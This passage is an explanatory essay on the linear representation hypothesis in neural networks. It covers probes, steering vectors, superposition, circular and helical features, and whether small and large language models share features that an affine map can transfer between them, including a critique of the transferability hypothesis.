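# The linear representation hypothesis and whether neural networks of different sizes learn the same features

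## Features, directions and what it means for two networks to share them

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is a claim about how neural networks encode what they have learned. While a network processes an input, such as a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. According to the hypothesis, each property the network has learned to detect, such as the sentence being in French, corresponds to one direction in the space of those lists. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, rely on the hypothesis when they read properties from a language model or steer its behaviour. A related claim, universality, is that networks trained separately on similar data learn to detect the same properties. If both claims held across model sizes, a researcher might find a direction in a small model and use a simple formula to convert it into the matching direction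 in a large one. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes this possibility as a hypothesis.

### Hidden states and features

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Bello and colleagues write the step as

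h_{l+1}(x) = h_l(x) + F_l(h_l(x))

where x is the input, h_l(x) is the hidden state (or activation) at layer l, and F_l is whatever that layer adds. The running sum goes by the name of residual stream. The number of entries in a hidden state is the model's width, and the representation space of a layer is the space in which its hidden states lie.

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer releases together, usually with the same tokenizer and similar training data. Suppose a small model in a family has width 2,000 and a large one has width 4,000, and both read the same text. At a chosen layer, the small model produces 2,000 numbers per token and the large model 4,000. These can't be compared entry by entry, and equal widths would not help much. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why for word vectors. If you multiply them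 all by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that follow by the inverse of M, the model computes exactly what it did before, in different coordinates. Some layers single out particular axes because they apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, but in general entry 17 of one model has no reason to match entry 17 of another.

The comparison therefore has to be between features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". The term is surprisingly hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and favoured one on which a feature is a property that would reliably get its own neuron in any large enough network. That definition partly assumes that models agree, so it is awkward to use when asking whether they do. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*,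 use the word for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate in a model's states. This looser sense is safer here.

Researchers mostly use probes to measure features and steering vectors to manipulate them. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on hidden states. For the French feature, a researcher collects hidden states from French and English passages and fits a weighted sum of their entries that is positive for French and negative for English. A steering vector is a vector that the researcher adds to the hidden state while the model is running. A common way to compute one is to subtract the average state on English passages from the average state on French ones. The vector works if adding it makes the model continue an English prompt in French.

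### The hypothesis as a formula

Written out, the LRH is

h(x) = b + c₁(x)w₁ + c₂(x)w₂ + … + cₙ(x)wₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction for feature i, cᵢ(x) is how strongly the input x activates it, and b is a fixed offset. For any one input, only a few of the cᵢ are nonzero. The page of Flaubert activates French, past tense and perhaps literary narration, while the coefficients for Python code and Korean surnames stay at zero. Only the final sum is linear. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, so the computation that recognises French can be arbitrarily complex.

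The number of features n can exceed the width. A space of 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. It causes interference, because an active French feature looks like slight activity in every feature whose direction partly aligns with its own. The interference is low when few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to compress 20 synthetic features into about five dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions, and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features active less often, the network stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

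In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng recall a classical result about the width superposition needs: if at most k of m features are active at once, a width that grows as k log(m/k) is enough, provided the decoding may be nonlinear. With a million features and a hundred active, k log(m/k) is about 920, before a constant factor. They split the LRH into linear representation (the features add up as vectors) and linear accessibility (a linear probe can recover each one). A model could be wide enough by this formula but too narrow for linear probes to work well.

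In a real model, nobody knows the directions or the coefficients in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that estimates both. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of coefficients, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. The learned directions form a feature dictionary, and one of its entries may be active almost only on French text. The estimate is not unique, however. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that one can mix the directions and apply the inverse change to the coefficients without altering any reconstructed state. Requiring sparse coefficients reduces this freedom but in general does not remove it.

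### One name, several hypotheses

The formula doesn't specify how many of a model's features it covers. Lewis Smith's 2024 essay on the "strong" feature hypothesis distinguished a strong form, in which all or nearly all of the features a network uses have their own directions, from a weak form, in which some or many do. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence for the weak form was good and the strong form was speculative. He also separated both from monosemanticity, the further assumption that each direction has a meaning a person can understand on its own. In a later review of the essay, he wished he had been bolder. He now considered the strong view wrong, especially when it includes monosemanticity, and remained sceptical of the version without it.

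The strong form can be refuted, and features that models lay out on circles already count against it. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak form can't be, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was never among the "some" features it covers. To make claims checkable, they propose stating each one for a single model, layer, feature and set of inputs, with a tolerance for error. In the running example, the claim might be that a linear probe at layer 12 of the small model separates French from English newspaper paragraphs with at most 2% error.

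What counts as "linear" varies as well. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses:

- Subspace: differences between matched pairs all point the same way, so that the vector for "roi" minus the vector for "king" is parallel to "reine" minus "queen".
- Measurement: a linear probe can recover the probability that the output is French.
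- Intervention: adding a suitable vector switches the output from English to French and leaves other concepts, such as male or female, alone.

They then prove how the senses are connected, using a simple description of a model's last step. The model assigns a vector λ(x) to the context and a vector γ(y) to each candidate next word, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). A French direction among the word vectors acts as a probe. Given that the next word is either "king" or "roi", the log-odds of "roi" are a linear function of λ(x) whose coefficients are that direction. A French direction among the context vectors, such as the vector for "Il est le" minus the vector for "He is the", acts as a steering vector.

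A concept's steering vector and its probe are generally different vectors, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues show that when an invertible matrix A is used to rewrite the representation space, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w must become A^{-⊤}w (the inverse of A, transposed) to keep giving the same readings. The two may therefore coincide in one coordinate system and differ in another. Park and colleagues propose a way of measuring angles, based on the covariance of the word vectors, in which the two coincide and concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Their proofs cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, and only concepts that come in contrasting pairs. A sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the definitions to features with no natural opposite,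 such as "is an animal", and gives estimates for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

If the French passages in a sample are mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French may partly learn to detect men. Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the information can be read from the model's activations. Testing whether the model uses that information to choose the next word requires an intervention such as steering.

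### Where the ideas came from

Linear structure first attracted wide attention in word vectors, which small networks learn by predicting which words occur near each other. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google popularised the observation that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen". This arithmetic works better for some analogies than for others. Lee and colleagues write that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but under 30% in a larger and more varied one.

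The idea of a linear map between two separately trained networks is just as old. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors on English and Spanish text independently. They then used the 5,000 most frequent words and their dictionary translations to fit a matrix W that brings the English vectors as close as possible to their Spanish counterparts. They tested the map on the next 1,000 words, using vectors trained on a large news corpus. The nearest Spanish word was the right translation 53% of the time, and the right translation was among the nearest five 75% of the time. The figure of almost 90% in the paper's abstract applies only to the roughly half of the test words with the highest confidence scores. The two sets of vectors can differ in width. In experiments on a smaller corpus, the best English-to-Spanish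 map went from 800 dimensions to 200, and they generally recommended source vectors two to four times as wide as the target vectors. Mapping from a large model to a small one is easier than the reverse, because the map can discard unneeded information.

Later work found the single map too simple. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fits separate maps to separate neighbourhoods of the word space, such as the words around "multivitamins". The maps differed more the further apart the neighbourhoods were. A single matrix for the whole space is then an average of many local maps, which translates many words correctly but misses the differences between neighbourhoods.

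The idea of universality comes from work on image recognition. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and searched for matching units. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) then stated the general claim, one of three they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them.) Like the LRH, universality has a strong form, in which separately trained models learn all the same features, and a weak form, in which they learn many of the same ones. The strong form is demanding for models of different sizes, because it requires that the larger model have no features the smaller one lacks.

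The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common only after Elhage and colleagues used it in 2022. Lee and colleagues count two new papers with the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Bello and colleagues combine three ideas: each model's internal representations are linear, the models share the same features, and an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a fixed vector) converts one model's states into the other's. None of these ideas alone guarantees either of the others. An affine map is reasonable to look for because Park and colleagues show that applying any invertible affine map to a model's word vectors, with a compensating change to its context vectors, leaves every next-word probability unchanged. Training can therefore determine the coordinates only up to such a map.

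In an idealized example of two networks sharing features, the small model has width 2, with French along (1, 0) and past tense along (0, 1). The large model has width 3, with French along (0, 2, 1), past tense along (1, 1, 0) and an offset of (5, 0, 0). A French passage in the past tense gives (1, 1) in the small model and (6, 3, 1) in the large one. Multiplying any small-model state by the matrix whose columns are (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 0), then adding (5, 0, 0), gives the matching large-model state.

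Suppose the large model represents politeness instead of past tense. Both models are still perfectly linear. Two French passages in the same tense, one polite and one rude, produce identical states in the small model and different states in the large one. No function, linear or not, can map the small model's states to the large model's, because it would have to give two outputs for one input. Linearity within each model therefore doesn't guarantee that the models share features or that such a map exists. In real text, tense and politeness would be correlated, so a fitted map would still recover part of the large model's states. This makes partial success weak evidence that the features match.

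An affine map can exist between two models even when some of their features don't correspond to single directions. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes a plane rather than a single direction. If both the small and the large model do this, a rotation and a stretch will map one circle onto the other. Yao and colleagues note more generally that invertible linear maps preserve both planes and lines. A good map between two models is therefore not evidence for the strong LRH in either.

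Sharing features also doesn't guarantee that an affine map can turn one network's representations into the other's. Suppose the small model represents the seven days of the week along a straight line and the large model represents them around a circle. Both models distinguish all seven days, but an affine map can only send a line to another line or to a point, so it can't produce the circle. In the other direction, an affine map can flatten the circle onto a line, but the days will then be out of order.

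Two models can represent the same features linearly and still not be related by an affine map. A small model with too few dimensions might store French and Python code as exact opposites, like the pairs in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, while a large model gives them perpendicular directions. Any affine map that sends the small model's French direction to the large model's French direction must then send Python code to the reverse of that direction, not to the large model's Python direction. The argument that Bello and colleagues give for their hypothesis also requires the same features to be active to the same degree in both models. If the French coefficient in one grew as the square of the coefficient in the other, the relation would be a curve.

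An exact map from the large model's states to the small model's does not show that the two have the same features, because the matrix may send thousands of the large model's features to zero. An invertible map rules this out, since it lets one recover each model's states from the other's, but it does not show that both models use the same information. The small model might carry a trace of "this text is French" that none of its later layers uses, while the large model relies on that information to choose its next word. The map would still be exact, and only interventions in both models would reveal the difference.

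## Evidence from single models that features are linear, and how it changes with size

### The Othello model

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player who encloses a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the enclosed discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a small transformer with eight layers and a width of 512, on long lists of legal moves such as "A4". The training data contained neither the rules nor any picture of the board, but the network learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. The researchers then trained probes to read from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes, which are small networks themselves, recovered the board well, but linear probes did not. OthelloGPT looked like a counterexample to the strong LRH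 because it tracked the board but did not seem to encode it in directions.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained new linear probes on the same network with different labels. The probes classified each disc as "mine" (the current player's colour) or "yours" (the opponent's colour).

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, earliest layer | Accuracy, best layer |
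|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Algebra explains the gap. Let m be 1 for a disc of the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when the current player is black and −1 when it is white. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. If the model has one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can compute any weighted sum of the two, plus a constant, but no such sum has the same sign as the product for all four combinations of m and t. The probe therefore fails even though the model contains the information needed. A non-linear probe succeeds because it can approximate the product. The 75% is roughly what a probe would score by identifying the empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc, since about half the squares are empty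 over an average game. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

To find out whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partial games and picked a disc to turn over in each. They added the matching probe direction to the residual stream at every layer and compared the predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors per game on average, against 2.72 without the intervention. The more complicated editing method of the original study gave 0.12. (Steering a language model is often far less reliable, as Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found for many target behaviours.)

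The board directions don't explain everything the network does. From about move 30, it often had all the legal moves right before the layer where the probes could read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect it has shortcuts for the endgame. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network probably combines several methods.

They also give an example in which the choice of feature decides whether a representation counts as linear. Suppose a network that computes gravitational force has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. This is a non-linear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. A defender of the LRH can therefore answer many failed probes by relabelling the feature. For this reason, claims should name their model, layer, feature and dataset, as Lee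 and colleagues require. Stated this way, the Othello result is that a linear probe at the fifth layer Nanda and colleagues measured in OthelloGPT sorts squares into mine, yours and empty with 99% accuracy over games of random legal moves. The original result, which used black and white as labels, is about a different feature, and both results are true.

Lee and colleagues also ask researchers to specify whether each claim is about reading a feature or about the model using it. The layer matters because experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, whereas the existing proofs apply to the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

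Later studies repeated the Othello test in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" works even in an Othello model with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the seven models' board features were very similar. This agrees with universality, but Othello is an easy case because it constrains a model more tightly than ordinary text does. The moves completely determine the board, and the board determines which moves are legal, so training on this task strongly favors tracking the same 64 squares in every network.

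### Circles, spirals and onions

Some cases are harder to resolve by relabelling. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any two directions span a plane, so they needed a test for whether a plane holds one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, for example, and dog breeds might be parts that are never active together.

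To search for irreducible features, the researchers grouped similar directions in the feature dictionaries of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Three of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 contained recognisable circles, in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century appeared in order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers did not know why they had found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features. Such features may be rare, or the search may have missed them.

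Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circles. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They then moved the hidden state for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state did. GPT-2, a much smaller model, also has the circles, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, while Mistral solved 31 and Llama solved 29. A small model can therefore have the same feature as a large one without being able to use it as well. The larger models may not always use the circle to compute the answer, though. A 2026 paper by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reports that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition.

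Circular features contradict the version of the strong LRH in which every feature is a single direction, but they are consistent with a looser version that allows each feature a small linear subspace. Engels and colleagues say their circles are linear in this looser sense. An affine map can still take the circles from one model to another.

It has since become less clear how much the weekdays count against the one-dimensional version. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle measured continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, with the main results from Llama. When they moved the state around the circle at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each of the seven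 days and changed quickly in between. They reproduced the time-of-day shifts, but explicit clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. By comparison, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the state up to halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

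Uncertain prompts don't fill the gaps between days either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the state stayed on the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved inwards as the prompt became less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a ring. If so, one can describe the weekdays as seven ordinary features, with at most one active at a time, whose directions happen to share a plane. The distance from the centre would then be the active feature's coefficient, and this example would not contradict the strong LRH, although the directions overlap far more than the nearly perpendicular ones in superposition. The evidence is limited because part of the step-like response comes from the weekday words in the model's output vocabulary, and because days are already discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such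 as colour for future work.

Numbers can have a more complicated shape. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, that language models lay them out on a helix. Lee and colleagues list the result for numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A simple helix puts the number a at

(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

so that the first coordinate grows with the number while the other two go round a circle. With T = 10, the numbers 13 and 23 have the same angle, and the angle gives the last digit. A linear probe for the size of the number would work well here, and a researcher who tried only that probe would never notice the circle.

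Like the circle, the helix contradicts only the claim that each feature has one direction, since it fits in a few dimensions. An affine map can turn one helix into another with the same period, but it can't turn a line into a helix or a circle. The three models in this example have 6 to 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show whether small models have the helix.

The strongest counterexample comes from a different kind of network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it needs in a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to memorise and repeat sequences of tokens. The smallest networks, with widths of 48 and 64, marked a token's position by the magnitude of its vector, not its direction.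 Csordás and colleagues compare the result to the layers of an onion, because every direction cuts through several layers at once.

Decimal digits illustrate the onion code in simplified form. A network could store the sequence 3, 1, 4 as the single number 3.14, with each position worth a tenth of the one before. No linear function of 3.14 returns the middle digit, but removing the digits one by one recovers all three. This refutes even a version of the strong LRH that allows features to have several dimensions, because the positions have no separate subspaces. However, the table of counterexamples by Lee and colleagues lists the onion code only for GRUs.

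The wider GRUs, at 128, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, learned to store each position's token in its own linear subspace, as the LRH predicts, though their states were also compatible with an onion-like mechanism. So networks that do the same task and hold the same information can still encode it differently depending on their width. In the decimal picture, the wide network stores (3, 1, 4) as three separate entries. A linear map with weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01 turns them into 3.14, so an affine map from the wide network to the narrow one is possible, but no affine map can recover the three entries from 3.14. A method that finds features in a small model and transfers them to a large one needs a map from narrow to wide, so it would fail for such features.

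### The same features in small and large models

To see how features change with size in language models, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for the same 100-plus features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed individual neurons inside the layers, not directions in the residual stream. Each probe could use at most k neurons, and they reduced k from 256 to 1. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron comes close to matching the feature.

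On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, but the effect of size varied by feature. Parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" changed little with size. Many facts about people, such as their occupation, and some features of context had dedicated neurons only in the larger models. The researchers connect this to an earlier hypothesis that models learn features in order of how much each improves prediction, so larger models also learn the less useful ones. Other features seem to split. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A few features appeared at some sizes and not at others, with no clear pattern.

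The models at both ends of the series detect French, but the feature has a different role in each. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off one French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, its prediction error on French text rose by 8%. Switching off one in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the error by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and presumably many of them contribute to its predictions on French text.

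These results are about neurons, but a feature without its own neuron can still have a direction. In Pythia 1B, for example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that respond to the compound word "social security", each of which also responds to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they examined. A weighted sum of neurons is a direction, so this is superposition in a real language model. A feature that seems to appear only in larger models may therefore have existed in smaller ones, spread across more neurons.

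Feature splitting matters more for maps between models. An affine map from a large model to a small one can merge several features for capitals into one, but the reverse map can separate them only by predicting which one applies from other features of the text.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed the hidden states themselves, so their results bear more directly on the LRH. They ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Llama 2 and Pythia models, then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or the date. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe predicts for inputs not used to fit it. The probes use hidden states from 60% of the way through each Llama 2 model so that the sizes are comparable.

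| What the probe predicts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Death year of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

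Linear probes predicted the locations of cities and countries about equally well from all three Llama 2 models, but model size mattered more for obscure places, such as a bridge in New York. Non-linear probes were hardly better than linear ones and sometimes worse. Accuracy also rose with size in the Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but remained well below Llama 2's. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that training data explains the gap, since Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. If they are right, two models of the same size can differ more than a small and a large model from the same family.

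Some of the improvement with size may come from the probe. The hidden state has 4,096 entries in the 7B model and 8,192 in the 70B model, so the probe for the larger model has twice as many weights to fit.

A high R² also doesn't prove that a model has a direction for latitude. The model might only have a feature for each country, from which the probe could learn each country's average latitude. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time while fitting the probe and then tested it on that country. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance would give 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164 in the 70B model and from 0.071 to 0.170 in the 7B model. The probes put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong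 position. When they left out boroughs of New York, the error in the 7B model was 0.473, almost as bad as chance. They took the results as weak evidence for real coordinates and could not rule out a hierarchy of regional features.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data and suggests that dates, too, have more structure than one line. It searches layer 16 of Llama 2 7B for functions of the release date that a linear probe can predict, and finds at least five, which together trace a curve through the representation space. The earlier result still holds, because a date can be readable along one direction even if the model's full representation of it curves through several others.

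### How often the training text must mention a fact

Why do some features become linear and others not? Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an answer in the training data. They studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. Here "linear" means that one affine map, used inside a single model, replaces most of the model's computation. If s is the hidden state for "France" at a middle layer and o is the final state from which the model predicts "Paris", then

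o ≈ Ws + b

with the same W and b for every country. Merullo and colleagues calculated W from eight examples per relation, by averaging how the final state responds to small changes in s. Their main test was an intervention. They used the map to edit the state for one subject so that the model should give another subject's answer, for example "guitar" where it would have said that Miles Davis plays the trumpet. The share of edits that work is the relation's causality score, and they counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if the score was above 0.9.

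They then counted how often the two terms of each fact occurred in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data in order, they could do this at eight points during training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The counts correlated strongly with the causality scores (r = 0.82), and more strongly than the counts of either term alone. Above a certain average count, relations were consistently linear, and it made no difference how early in training they reached it. The threshold was lower in the larger models:

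| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |

A relation whose terms occur together 2,000 times would thus be reliably linear in OLMo-7B but might not be in OLMo-1B. For such a relation, an affine map between the two models could not simply transfer OLMo-1B's W, because OLMo-1B may have no W that works. The most frequent relations should be linear in both models.

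Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to draw a conclusion about size. GPT-J was also trained on a different dataset, and the two OLMo models come from different releases. Some relations below the threshold were also linear, so the threshold is not a strict requirement.

A model can also know a fact without representing the relation linearly. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. The stars and their constellations occurred together 21 times on average in the training data. How the model recalls these facts is unknown. Early in training, a relation can also be linear before the model knows most of the facts. The relation between foods and their countries had a causality score of 65% when accuracy was 42%.

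The link between frequency and linearity partly carries over from one model to another. Merullo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates how often a term occurred in OLMo's training data from how linear its relations are, then applied it to GPT-J without refitting. For the objects of relations, such as "Paris", 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for estimates based on the probabilities GPT-J gives to the right answers. All of this evidence is correlational. Lee and colleagues list as open problems whether frequent co-occurrence causes a relation to become linear and whether other factors matter. One way to find out would be to train models on the same text but with chosen facts made more or less frequent.

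## Theoretical reasons for and against a shared basis

If the training text largely determines which features become linear, two models trained on the same text should share many of these features, and a simple map might connect their hidden states. The theoretical arguments for such a map are fairly good when the models have equal width and make the same predictions, but much weaker when one model is small and the other is large.

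### The transferability hypothesis and its derivation

The linear representation transferability (LRT) hypothesis of Bello and colleagues is about a source model S and a target model T that share a tokenizer and training data. It claims that there is a layer in each model, a matrix A and a fixed vector p such that

h_T(x) ≈ A h_S(x) + p

for every input x from the kind of text that both models saw in training. Bello and colleagues deliberately leave the size of the permitted error open. They suggest that a more formal version could limit the probability of an error above some threshold. Until someone sets that threshold, it is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. A map that explains 60% of the variance could count for it or against it.

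Their derivation starts from a universal list of n features. Each has a direction in a space of D dimensions, where D is larger than the width of either model. The directions form the rows of a matrix W_U, and c(x) lists how strongly the input activates each feature. The vector

u(x) = W_Uᵀ c(x)

then describes the input in the universal space. Neither model has D dimensions, so each stores a compressed version of u(x), using its own matrix P_S or P_T and its own offset:

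h_S(x) = P_Sᵀ u(x) + b_S

h_T(x) = P_Tᵀ u(x) + b_T

To get from the source to the target, one subtracts b_S, undoes the source's compression, applies the target's compression and adds b_T. A compression has no true inverse, so the derivation uses the pseudoinverse (written †), which picks the shortest universal vector that would produce the observed source state. The result is

A = P_Tᵀ (P_Sᵀ)†  and  p = b_T − A b_S.

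The derivation uses the same c(x) in both models' equations, so it assumes that their feature activations are equal and isn't evidence that they are. Bello and colleagues pair layers at a similar relative depth to make this assumption more plausible.

The claim that a universal space exists also has little content by itself, because it is true of any two networks that read the same inputs. Take the 2B and 9B models of the Gemma 2 family, which have widths of 2,304 and 3,584. Concatenate their states into a single vector of 5,888 numbers, and let P_S select the first 2,304 and P_T the rest. Both equations then hold exactly, even if the models have nothing in common. The derivation never uses the sparsity of c(x). But the formula for A gives a matrix of zeros, because the parts that the two models keep don't overlap. The hypothesis therefore requires the source to keep most of what the target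 keeps.

Bello and colleagues looked for this overlap in feature dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learned at layer 20 of the two Gemma models, with 16,384 directions in each dictionary. They fitted a matrix to map each direction in the 9B dictionary to the direction with the same index in the 2B dictionary. The total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) was about 114, which is small per entry, and random matrices of the same dimensions gave much larger errors. They call this strong evidence for their framework.

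This result looks much weaker when compared with a chance baseline. Directions in such dictionaries normally have length 1. If these do, predicting zero for every entry would give an error of √16,384 = 128. A fit with 3,584 adjustable weights for each column would reduce that to about √(16,384 − 3,584) ≈ 113 even if the dictionaries were unrelated. In that case, the random matrices must have had longer rows, which would explain their larger errors. A result at chance level wouldn't count against shared features either, because separately trained autoencoders number their features in an arbitrary order and the fit assumes that the numbers match. The steering experiments in the same paper are better evidence.

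### What the small model leaves out

The pseudoinverse recovers only the part of u(x) that the source kept. If Π is the projection onto that part, the map predicts P_Tᵀ Π u(x) where the target has P_Tᵀ u(x), so the error is

P_Tᵀ (u(x) − Π u(x)).

This is zero for all inputs only if the target also drops everything the source dropped, which is possible for a narrower target but not for a wider one that uses all of its dimensions.

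Suppose the universal space has one dimension each for French, past tense and politeness. The features are uncorrelated, with variances of 4, 4 and 1. The large model keeps all three, and the small model keeps only French and past tense. A text with values (2, −1, 1) has the state (2, −1, 1) in the large model and (2, −1) in the small one.

Mapping from large to small is exact, because the map only deletes the last number. The best prediction from small to large is (2, −1, 0), because the small model's state contains no information about politeness. This map explains 8/9 (89%) of the variance but misses one of the three features. No vector in the small model maps to the large model's politeness direction, so the map can't be used to obtain a steering vector for politeness.

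The explained variance could stay the same even if the small model lacked many more features. If the large model had 100 rare features with a variance of 0.01 each instead of politeness, the small model would lack 100 of the large model's 102 features, and the map would still explain 89% of the variance.

Correlations raise the score further. Suppose the polite texts in the sample are mostly French, so that politeness and French have a correlation of 0.8. Unlike the pseudoinverse formula, a map fitted by least squares will use this correlation to predict 64% of the variance in politeness, which raises the total explained variance to 96%. The small model still has no politeness feature, and the map will predict that a rude French text is polite.

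Width also limits the mapping, whatever the features are. A matrix that turns 2,304 numbers into 3,584 has rank at most 2,304, so its outputs span at most 64% of the target's dimensions. Along the remaining 1,280 dimensions, the mapped states never vary. The map can still lose less than 36% of the variance, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and fitting favours the directions with the most variance. Under superposition, the map might distort many features but lose few completely, because a feature direction that is random relative to the reachable subspace has, on average, 64% of its squared length inside it. The closest direction the map can produce would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real one, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

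### What identical predictions imply

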